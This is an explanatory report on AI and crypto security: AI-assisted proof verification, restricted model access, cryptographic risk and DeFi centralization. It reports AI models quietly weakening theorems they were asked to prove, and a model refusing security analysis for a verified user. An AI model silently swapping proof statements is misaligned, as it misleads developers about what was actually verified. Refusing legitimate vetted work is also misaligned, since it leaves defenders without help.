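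A failed proof can be more useful than a successful one. Park next tried the AI on a vault, a contract that takes deposits and issues its own tokens as claims on them. The AI had to prove that no deposit, withdrawal or profit could ever lower the value behind each vault token. It abandoned the proof and produced a counterexample. Alice deposits 7 coins and gets 7 vault tokens, the vault earns 1 coin, and Alice withdraws 7 coins. Rounding cancels all her tokens, which leaves 1 coin in the vault and no tokens. The next depositor then gets tokens at the starting price of one coin each.

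That reset is related to a well-known way to steal from such vaults. Park added small constants to the price formula, a standard fix, and the AI proved the property in about 150 lines. Category Labs' *AI-assisted formal verification of real C++ in the Monad execution client* (2026) describes the same effect in software for the Monad blockchain, where leading models often missed bugs in ordinary review but found them when asked to write proofs. A proof must cover every case, so the model can't stop after the first finding.

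### What AI changes about proofs

People have been able to check proofs by machine for nearly 60 years, as Buterin noted in his May 2026 essay, but few did because writing proofs in a form a machine could check was so laborious. AI has quickly changed this. Cook (2026) pointed out in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* that OpenAI published its proof about the equations of fluid flow with a machine-checkable version in Lean, and that such versions were "excruciatingly tedious" to produce until very recently.

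Lean (2026) reports that Ilya Sergey of the National University of Singapore used AI to verify the borrow checker of Move, a smart contract language. A borrow checker rejects programs that could use a piece of data in conflicting ways. The work came to 39,000 lines and took 27 working days, compared with an estimated five to six months without AI. By that estimate, AI made the work four or five times faster. It handled repairs and routine cases, but new proof strategies still needed a person.

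Somebody also has to check what the AI has proved. Buterin wrote that one model he used had replaced the statement it was supposed to prove with an easier one. Lean accepts such a proof because the easier statement is true, so a developer who doesn't reread the theorem has no assurance that the original statement holds.

Even a valid proof covers only the properties someone specified. Christopher writes in *Crypto's Formal Verification Moment* that a proof is "only as good as its rules". The token theorem above doesn't restrict who may send tokens, so a program that let any stranger move Alice's balance to his own account would still satisfy it, because the total would stay the same.

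Buterin collected cases where verified software failed. CompCert, a verified compiler for the language C, produced bad code because its developers had not specified the size limit on a number in one kind of instruction. In November 2025 the engineer Filippo Valsorda reported that a partly verified cryptographic library gave different keys on different machines for the same input. The mistake was in a part that nobody had finished verifying. Hardware can also leak a correct program's secrets. Someone who measures small changes in a chip's power use can sometimes work out the private key.

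### A small core or the whole program

The STARK, a proof that a long computation gave a certain result, is one candidate for the small secure core in Buterin's May essay. Its security property is short: if the check passes, either the program gives that output or somebody has broken the hash function. Another project writes Ethereum's transaction engine in low-level machine instructions for speed, and aims to prove that this version always behaves like a slower, readable one.

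The readable version could still be wrong. Buterin acknowledged that ten engines might match one another and still share a fatal flaw. He proposes stating the intention in several independent ways (tests, data types, a readable program and a list of properties) and having a machine check that they agree. A misunderstanding would then go undetected only if it appeared in all of them.

Buterin's September call to verify whole programs is consistent with the small core if the core is a short list of programs, each with complete proofs. The hard part is then defining "secure". According to *Buterin'den kriptoda yapay zeka korkusuna yanıt*, Buterin said a definition has to cover how an attacker might interfere, how information might leak and what happens when software or hardware components fail. He thought reading these conditions would still be more manageable than reading all the code, at least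 for messaging protocols, cryptographic systems and isolated environments for running programs.

The audit firm zkSecurity is more cautious. It advises against demanding proofs for an entire codebase and would keep the strongest guarantees for the most critical properties. It also expects a new kind of audit, in which reviewers look for flaws in the specification and check that the software people run matches what was proved. The firm has a commercial interest because it sells this work, but the failures Buterin listed suggest a need for it.

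### What developers have verified so far

The finished work mostly covers components. *Formal Verification*, by the Ethereum engineering company Nethermind, describes proofs about SP1, a system that generates zero-knowledge proofs that a program ran correctly. Nethermind proved that SP1's circuits for basic arithmetic add 32-bit numbers correctly. Covering the full instruction set is a long-term goal. StarkWare, which builds systems based on STARKs, says its proofs for the basic instructions of its newest prover are nearly complete. It has also begun proving some privacy features correct before building them.

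The Zcash circuit is a better test because the proof came after a real failure. Two zkSecurity consultants spent a week auditing Orchard and its supporting code, starting on 8 June 2026. zkSecurity's *Zcash Orchard* (2026) reports a machine-checked proof that the entire main circuit enforces the intended rules, and the audit found no flaw affecting the live system. This much progress in a week would have been remarkable a year or two earlier.

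zkSecurity acknowledges two gaps in the proof. First, the circuit was translated into Lean by hand with help from AI tools, and no automated check ties the translation to the code that Zcash runs, so the auditors could have verified a slightly different circuit. Second, people did not review every specification. The hash function's circuit was unsound for empty messages, and the AI quietly excluded that case from the theorem by requiring each message to contain at least one piece. This caused no harm because Orchard never hashes empty messages, but another project that reused the code might have been exposed to the flaw. zkSecurity is now working to close both gaps.

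Park's token proof has a similar gap because it covers a model in Lean, not the compiled contract on the blockchain. This is probably the main obstacle for a small team now. An AI agent can produce the proof in an afternoon, but writing the specification and linking it to the live code still require someone who understands both. Such a proof also doesn't protect against stolen keys or deceived employees.

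### Access to the best models

AI companies restrict their models' strongest hacking abilities to keep them from criminals, and honest researchers run into the same restrictions.

More than 70 signatories, including exchanges, miners and open-source groups, backed the Bitcoin Policy Institute's August letter asking for better access to AI models, according to Bitcoin Magazine's *Chinese AI Beats Restricted OpenAI and Anthropic Cybersecurity Models, Bitcoin Industry Warns*. They complained that American models refuse legitimate security work and that some developers had turned to Chinese ones as a result.

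OpenAI already had a trusted-access programme, and in February it had promised $10 million in credits for defensive work. But joining the programme didn't always help. According to MGR Online's *Bitcoin community warns American AI companies' strict restrictions are pushing us*, the system refused to continue analysing code for Rob Hamilton, chief executive of the bitcoin insurance company AnchorWatch, even though he had verified his identity months earlier.

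In July, before the bitcoin letter appeared, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, responded to a different letter that supported open models. He disagreed that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers and thought the opposite at least as likely, according to Fortune's *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (2026). His objection applies less to the bitcoin groups, who asked for access only for vetted people. Anthropic limits access in this way. It offers its strongest model to the public as Fable, with strict cybersecurity safeguards, and security organizations can apply for the version it calls Mythos.

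How much the restrictions hurt defenders depends on the alternatives. In a joint British and American government evaluation in July, Kimi K3, a Chinese model anyone can download, scored 32.2 percent on a hacking test called ExploitBench, according to iProUP's *Vitalik Buterin advierte que la IA ultra regulada podría profundizar la desigualdad*. Leading closed American models averaged 76.2 percent. A defender with full access to those models therefore has a large lead over a thief who must rely on downloaded ones, but loses it if the American model refuses to answer. A thief who steals an account or uses prompts to bypass a model's safeguards may then be ahead.

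Buterin doesn't want access to depend on who the user is. He praised Kimi's maker, Moonshot AI, for deliberately leaving advanced attack skills out of the training of its next version, and said that restricting uses is much less serious than restricting users. He feared a society with several classes of citizen, sorted by credentials and nationality. The bitcoin groups had asked for something close to that, with privileged access for themselves. His alternative also has a drawback, because a model that can't attack a contract can't use test attacks to show the owner its flaws before a real attacker finds them. But it would give the world time that he said it needs to review old code and verify new code.

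Governments now also influence access to the most capable models. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes a US executive order of June 2026 under which developers can voluntarily let the government preview these models before any other trusted partner. Ten days after the order, and three days after Anthropic launched Fable 5, a further directive forced the company to withdraw the model until July. A crypto team that relies on such a model for its defence can suddenly lose it for reasons unrelated to crypto.

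### Cryptography is a harder case

Developers can fix a programming mistake, but if someone finds a fast way to solve the mathematical problem that a signature method relies on, every program using that method becomes insecure at once, even those without bugs. Defenders cannot prove in advance that no such shortcut exists. Confidence in ECDSA, the method that protects most bitcoin and ether, rests on decades of failed attempts to break it, and AI may now allow many more attempts in a short time.

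When Buterin and Justin Drake gave their warnings in October, Buterin supported his with the history of RSA, a cryptographic method from the 1970s that relies on the difficulty of splitting a huge number into its prime factors. If trying divisors one by one were the best approach, a 64-byte number would be far too large to factor. Mathematicians found much better approaches over the following decades, and safe RSA keys now need nearly 400 bytes. CoinGape's *Vitalik Buterin Warns AI Could Weaken Crypto Security in 2 Years* quotes him asking what follows "if AI will bring us 50 years of math in 2 years". Elliptic curves, on which ECDSA is based, might have a similar undiscovered weakness, and so might lattices, the grids of points in many dimensions behind several methods designed to resist quantum computers.

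He prefers signatures made only from hash functions because they have no neat mathematical structure to exploit. In the simplest version, Alice prepares to sign one yes-or-no answer by picking two random secret numbers and publishing the hash of each. She later reveals the first number to say yes or the second to say no, and anyone can hash it and compare the result with the published hash. A forger would have to run the hash function backwards. Real methods such as SPHINCS extend this idea to whole messages, but their signatures are thousands of bytes long, compared with about 64 bytes for ECDSA.

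Hashes also explain the advice to use fresh addresses. Most bitcoin and ether addresses show only a hash of the public key until the owner first spends from them. A thief who could break ECDSA would have no public key to attack before then, and little time afterwards if the owner moved everything out in the same payment. For wallets that need several people's signatures, Buterin suggested collecting them off the blockchain to minimize the hours between revealing a key and abandoning it.

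Privacy is harder to protect because long-standing results show that nobody can build public-key encryption from hashes alone. Messages stored on a blockchain stay there, and someone who copies them today can read them after a later breakthrough. Buterin therefore advised against putting encrypted notes on a blockchain and recommended larger keys wherever people have to use lattices. The Ethereum Foundation aims to make its main network resistant to quantum computers by 2029, which would be too late if Drake's worst case of a few months came true or if lattices weakened within two years.

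Anthropic and OpenAI have found cryptographic weaknesses, which gives these worries some support. They told the US government about the weaknesses, which they say pose no immediate threat to the public. In a joint statement on 5 December 2026, they said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks. Access is a problem here too, because while the findings stay restricted, outside developers can't judge how serious they are or take them into account when choosing a replacement for ECDSA.

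This limits Buterin's argument about code but doesn't refute it. One example is a theorem in his May essay about the messaging app Signal. Researchers proved in Lean that an eavesdropper who could break the app's key exchange could also solve a problem that mathematicians believe is hard. That problem belongs to the same family as the one behind ECDSA. If an AI solved it, the proof would still be correct, but Signal's users would lose their protection. The STARK property is less exposed to this risk because it depends on a hash function, the part of cryptography Buterin trusts most.

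Buterin seems to accept the narrower version. In a speech in Mumbai on 3 November, he said that AI was invalidating long-held security assumptions, including that software contains only a moderate number of undiscovered flaws (Faridi, 2026, *Ethereum Co-Founder Vitalik Buterin Argues AI Is Undermining Crypto Security Assumptions*). His optimism always depended on developers changing how they write code. Since October, it has also depended on them replacing, in time, the signatures that the code relies on.

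## Whether security costs push crypto toward centralization

Even if AI eventually makes good security cheap, teams have to pay for it in the meantime. Variola argues that this cost drives out small teams and sends their users to a few large protocols and custodians (companies, such as exchanges, that hold other people's coins).

### What security costs a small team

Suppose security costs a protocol $500,000 a year whatever its size, and the protocol earns 1 percent of its deposits each year. It needs $50 million in deposits ($500,000 divided by 0.01) to cover security alone.

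| Deposits | Yearly revenue | Security as a share of revenue | Average yearly loss to thieves |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | $100,000 | 500% | $337,000 |
| $50 million | $500,000 | 100% | $1.7 million |
| $1 billion | $10 million | 5% | $33.7 million |

The last column uses Pigi Finance's estimate that exploits have cost DeFi 3.37 percent of its assets a year. At that rate, a protocol with $10 million would spend more on security than it loses to exploits in an average year, so it would lose money on the spending even if it prevented every theft. A protocol with $1 billion would recover the same budget by preventing 1.5 percent of its losses.

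Security is only partly a fixed cost, because a larger protocol usually has more code and attracts more capable thieves. But even if the billion-dollar protocol spent ten times as much on security, that would be only half its revenue.

Audit firms rarely publish their prices, but the team behind Bunni, a protocol for trading coins, gave a range after a thief took $8.4 million from the protocol in September 2025. According to The Block's *Bunni DEX shuts down after $8.4 million exploit, citing lack of funds* (2025), the team wrote that a secure relaunch would take "6-7 figures in audit and monitoring expenses alone", which it didn't have. The assumed $500,000 falls within that range.

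Bunni's deposits fell 97 percent in a month, from $50.8 million to $1.3 million, according to DefiLlama data reported by BeInCrypto. If Bunni earned 1 percent of deposits a year, its annual revenue dropped from about $508,000 to $13,000, and a $100,000 bill would have taken almost eight years to pay. Its real revenue may have been different, but few businesses could survive such a large fall in deposits.

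Bunni's case differs slightly from the sequence Variola describes, because Bunni could pay for security until the theft drove its depositors away. Before the theft, it had bought audits from two security firms, Trail of Bits and Cyfrin, and both missed the flaw, according to Particle.news' *Bunni DEX Permanently Shuts Down After $8.4 Million Exploit*.

Large protocols have less of an advantage in some kinds of security than in others. Rabetti and Zhang (2025), who studied thousands of audit reports, distinguish between audit firms, which charge a fixed fee, and bounty hunters, who earn money for the flaws they find. A bounty can grow with the sum at risk. Suppose a protocol promises 10 percent of the funds that a flaw endangers, the share that Bunni offered to let its thief keep. One serious flaw could then cost either a $10 million protocol or a billion-dollar one ten years of revenue. The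 large protocol could probably borrow the money more easily, but the bounty itself gives it no advantage. Large protocols do have an advantage in sorting through worthless AI-written reports, because that work costs a small team about as much as a large one.

AI has made searching for flaws very cheap, at $1.22 per contract in the December 2025 experiment. The price of an audit may not fall as far, because the buyer also pays people to work out what the program should do, discard false alarms and check the repairs. Bunni's estimate also included monitoring.

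Teams may also need audits more often, which could raise their security spending even if each audit gets cheaper. Suppose a team pays $90,000 for an audit every three years, or $30,000 a year. If AI halves the price but better models make a yearly audit necessary, the annual cost rises to $45,000. The team would save money only if the price fell by more than two thirds.

### Protocols that closed

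Several crypto projects closed in 2026 and gave security as a reason. The lending protocol ZeroLend shut down in February after three years, citing thin margins and rising security threats, according to Cryptonewz's *DeFi protocol ZeroLend shuts down after three years* (2026). Fixed security costs are hard to cover when margins are thin. But ZeroLend also blamed inactive blockchains, and a lender with few borrowers can fail without being hacked.

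Harmony fits Variola's argument best. Protos' *DeFi stalwart Balancer mulls shutdown after $130M hack* reported that Harmony announced in September that it would shut down its blockchain because of "threats posed by state actors and AI agents". It planned to move its operations to Ethereum, which would shift activity from a small network to a large one. But no company runs Ethereum, and the move wouldn't give a few organizations control of Harmony's users the way a move to an exchange would. Harmony also planned to start an AI video business, so it may have had other reasons to shut down its blockchain.

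Other projects closed because of thefts rather than the cost of preventing them. Step Finance, which ran a platform on Solana, lost up to $40 million on 31 January and announced its closure less than a month later. The thieves got in through the team's devices, not its smart contracts (Poddar, 2026, *Solana DeFi platform Step Finance shuts down after hack*), so a cheaper code audit would not have saved the company.

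The trading protocol Balancer shows how a theft can slowly ruin even a large project. It held more than $3 billion at its peak in 2021. In November 2025 thieves took about $128 million, and in March the company behind Balancer announced that it was winding down, according to The Block's *Balancer Labs to shut down after $128 million exploit* (2026). The protocol continued on a smaller budget. Its deposits fell from about $775 million before the theft to about $150 million by the time the company closed, according to Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Balancer Labs shuts down after $110 million hack*. By September they were down to $58 million.

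Chief executive Marcus Hardt then proposed closing the protocol too. He said the cost cuts had worked but revenue had not grown, and he had underestimated how long the theft would keep users away. At the assumed 1 percent, deposits of $58 million would bring in $580,000 a year, leaving $80,000 for everything else after a $500,000 security bill. Twenty-seven protocols had used Balancer's code. Small teams can save on security by sharing code, but one flaw can then threaten many of them.

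A team may also blame thieves for its own failures. When Abracadabra, which issued a token meant to be worth a dollar, proposed closing, it cited three thefts that had left about $21 million in bad debt. But White reports in *Abracadabra proposes winding down after string of hacks* that wallets Abracadabra controlled had moved about $8.3 million out of its treasury without explanation.

The closures also came in a year when young crypto companies struggled to raise money, and they weren't limited to DeFi. Protos reported that the exchange AscendEX announced in July that it was shutting down, amid doubts that it could pay pending withdrawals. In September the exchange CoinEx gave customers three months to leave before it would start charging 5 percent a month to hold their coins, so people who had moved to a small custodian for safety had to move again.

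### Where the users went

News of a closure rarely includes where users moved their money, and they don't always prefer a larger platform. After the KelpDAO theft in April 2026, depositors tried to withdraw $10 billion from Aave, the largest DeFi lending protocol, according to Bloomberg's *DeFi Rescue Hurts Anti-Wall Street Pitch After $10 Billion Run* (2026). Nobody had broken Aave's own code, but the theft had left it with loans that might never be repaid, and depositors wanted to get out before others did.

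One month of panic can't establish a trend. A better test would be to track the five largest protocols' share of DeFi deposits from year to year, counting each coin once even if its owner deposits it in one protocol and uses the receipt in another. A rising share would support Variola's claim only if the rise sped up after AI began to make attacks cheaper, because large lenders and exchanges also have other advantages, such as traders' preference for markets that already have many traders.

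The Coldcard theft of July and August 2026 gave people who held their own keys a reason to let a company hold them instead. US bitcoin ETFs took in money that quarter, and some of it may have come from people giving up self-custody. But coin prices were also rising, which attracts buyers, and in November investors withdrew about as much as they had put in over the summer.

Measuring exchange and fund holdings in bitcoin rather than dollars would remove the effect of price changes. Transfers out of Coldcard wallets are not enough to show a move away from self-custody, because owners of faulty devices needed new keys whether or not they still trusted it. Exchanges were not obviously safer by then either. In September thieves took $320 million in bitcoin from a wallet used by the Liquid Network, a blockchain, and later that month hackers robbed the exchange Bitget, as The Business Times' *Bitget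 suspends withdrawals after hackers take US$352 million* (2026) reported.

### Fixes that concentrate control

Security can centralize crypto even if no protocol closes, because some of the best emergency measures work by giving a few people power over everyone's funds.

The KelpDAO thief moved some of the money to Arbitrum, a blockchain built on top of Ethereum to make transactions cheaper. Arbitrum has a twelve-member Security Council, and any nine members can change its core contracts immediately. On 21 April 2026, three days after the theft, the council froze 30,766 ether, roughly a quarter of what the thief had taken.

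According to Arbitrum's *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026), the council temporarily changed the contract on Ethereum that passes messages to Arbitrum, so that it could send a transaction in another person's name without their private key. It sent one in the thief's name, which moved the ether to an address from which only a further decision by Arbitrum's voters could release it. The council then restored the original contract.

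Most people who replied on Arbitrum's forum were pleased, but some were also uneasy. Robby Greenfield, who thought the freeze was right, pointed out that nothing limits the method to thieves. Other members asked for published rules on when the council may act and whether the authorities can ask it to.

A group that can move coins also attracts legal claims. Arbitrum's voters decided to give the ether to a recovery effort after the theft, but victims of North Korean terrorism and other creditors served a restraining notice. A judge let the transfer continue, according to The Block's *LayerZero issues public apology for Kelp DAO exploit response* (2026). Such a notice would be pointless on a network where nobody can move another person's coins.

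Faster attacks make these powers more attractive, because a vote that takes days can't stop a theft that takes minutes. But thieves can also target the powers themselves, and the Drift theft relied on taking over a similar council. A power that can only pause withdrawals for a few days is safer, since a thief who gained control of it could delay users' withdrawals but not take their money.

Teams that can change a contract after release hold a similar power. A waiting period before each change gives users time to leave, but it also gives thieves time to study an announced fix and attack before it takes effect.

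Dependence on outside suppliers is harder to judge. Rabetti and Zhang drew on reports from hundreds of audit firms, so crypto teams have plenty of choice, although a few firms may do most of the audits. Far fewer companies make leading AI models, and a team can lose access to a model overnight.

### Fixes that spread control

KelpDAO's bridge ran on LayerZero, a system for sending messages between blockchains. Services called verifiers check that an event happened on one chain before a contract on the other acts on it, and each application chooses which verifiers have to agree. KelpDAO once required two verifiers but later required only one, run by the company LayerZero Labs, so the thieves only had to deceive that verifier.

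LayerZero first blamed KelpDAO for choosing a single verifier. KelpDAO replied that LayerZero's guides had recommended that setup, and cited an analysis in which 47 percent of about 2,665 active applications used it.

Three weeks after the theft, LayerZero (2026) conceded that it had "made a mistake" in letting its verifier act alone for large sums. Its verifier would no longer sign for applications that required no other verifier. The company also began moving its default settings to five required verifiers where possible, and at least three otherwise. Changing those defaults required approval from three of five keyholders, which LayerZero planned to raise to seven of ten.

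The benefit depends on how different the verifiers are. Suppose thieves have a 1 percent chance of compromising any one verifier in a year. If the chances are independent, the chance of compromising all three is one in a million. But if the three share a cloud provider, and thieves have a one-in-a-thousand chance of breaking into it, the risk is about one in a thousand, which is still a tenth of the risk of relying on one verifier. In its incident report, LayerZero Labs (2026) described steps to reduce such shared weaknesses, including using data from several independent sources and writing a second version of its verifier software in another programming language.

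This security fix involves more parties in verification, which counts against the claim that fixes centralize. It also adds little fixed cost, because applications pay verifiers when they send messages, and a small bridge sends few. Safer defaults probably help small teams most, since they are the least likely to employ someone who would question an unsafe default. The main drawback is reliability, because if five verifiers all have to agree, the bridge stops when any one of them goes offline.

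LayerZero Labs still sets the rules. It says an application that uses the default settings depends fully on the company's keyholders, and it will refuse to list tokens on its own services unless they meet its new requirements. But applications can choose a single verifier run by someone else, because nobody can change LayerZero's main contract. They can also leave, as KelpDAO did when it switched to a system from LayerZero's competitor Chainlink. Solv, a protocol with more than $700 million in bitcoin-backed tokens to move, made the same switch.

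Machine-checked proofs can make trust less centralized. Anyone can check a published proof with a free program such as Lean, so users who trust the proof's specification don't have to rely on an auditor's reputation.

### Whether large custodians are safer

Twice in two years, thieves took more from a single exchange than DeFi lost in the first half of 2026, which weakens the case for concentrating coins in large companies to keep them safe.

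On 21 February 2025, thieves took about $1.5 billion from the exchange Bybit. The coins were in cold storage, and several people had to approve each payment. Trail of Bits' *The $1.5B Bybit Hack* (2025) explains that the thieves changed what the approvers saw on their screens, so the approvers believed they were authorizing a routine transfer. The thieves did not exploit a flaw in a smart contract. The FBI's *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025) blamed the group it calls TraderTraitor, which investigators have also linked to the KelpDAO theft.

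On the day of the theft, Trail of Bits suspected malicious software on the approvers' own devices. LayerZero Labs later traced the theft to an attack on Safe{Wallet}, the wallet software that Bybit used. Requiring several approvals gave little protection because all the approvers relied on the same false information. Using three verifiers likewise gives little protection if they share a weakness.

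Trail of Bits concluded that organizations "below a certain security threshold" were now at serious risk. Its list of necessary defences included offline signing machines, software to detect intruders, staff training and practice attacks. The firm sells security services, but the list supports Variola's point that a team of five can't afford the defences it now needs. The team's users wouldn't necessarily be safe at an exchange, though, since Bybit had far more money to spend and still lost $1.5 billion.

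The thefts from Binance and Bitget in 2026 came to about $6.7 billion, equal to 77 percent of the $8.7 billion TRM had counted for the year when it added the Binance theft. But exchanges also hold a lot of money, and a customer's risk depends on the share lost. At the rate of the first half of 2026, DeFi was losing about 1.4 percent of its assets a year. Exchanges would have had to hold about $480 billion for $6.7 billion to be the same share, or about $200 billion for it to match DeFi's five-year average of 3.37 percent. Both amounts are possible in a market worth nearly $3 trillion, so exchanges could have been safer or more dangerous than DeFi that year.

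The result depends almost entirely on the Binance theft. Without it, exchanges would look much safer than DeFi. When a few companies hold most of the coins, losses are likely to be rare but enormous, so a good record in most years is a poor guide to the risk.

DeFi's losses also came largely from its centralized parts. The thefts from Drift and KelpDAO equal more than 60 percent of the DeFi losses that Quill Audits counted in the first half of 2026. In both cases the thieves targeted a small group or a single service with special powers. Removing such weak points might protect users more than moving their coins to a company with its own.

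### Who repays the victims

A large custodian can repay its customers after a theft, which a small protocol usually can't do. Variola says Phemex's users lost nothing in 2025. Bitget said its protection fund of more than $464 million would cover the $387.5 million stolen from it in September 2026 (Mascellino, 2026, *Bitget Restarts Bitcoin Withdrawals Following $387.5m Wallet Breach*). Customers may be better off with an exchange that repays stolen funds, even if it is robbed more often than a protocol that doesn't.

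But an exchange can keep this promise only if its fund is large enough. The theft from Bitget equalled more than 80 percent of its fund, and a second of the same size soon afterwards would have exceeded what remained. A loss like Binance's would have been more than thirteen times the whole fund. Bitget kept accepting deposits after the theft, but it stopped bitcoin withdrawals for four days and planned to hold back some other tokens until 2 October, eight days after the theft. In this case, spending more on security had given the thieves a way in, through a flaw in a security product that Bitget had bought from another company.

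DeFi can compensate people too, though less predictably. After the KelpDAO theft, a group of crypto projects raised more than $300 million, including a 5,000-ether gift and a 5,000-ether loan from LayerZero, according to The Block. Aave needed help because it faced an estimated $124 million to $230 million in bad debt. Bloomberg called the effort the largest coordinated rescue in DeFi's history and reported worries about moral hazard, which is people taking more risks when they expect others to cover their losses.

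Abracadabra got no such rescue. When it proposed to close, each of its dollar tokens had about four cents of usable backing. If depositors conclude that the industry will save Aave but not a small lender, they have a reason to choose Aave even if its code is no safer. Small teams would then lose customers even if their security costs were low.
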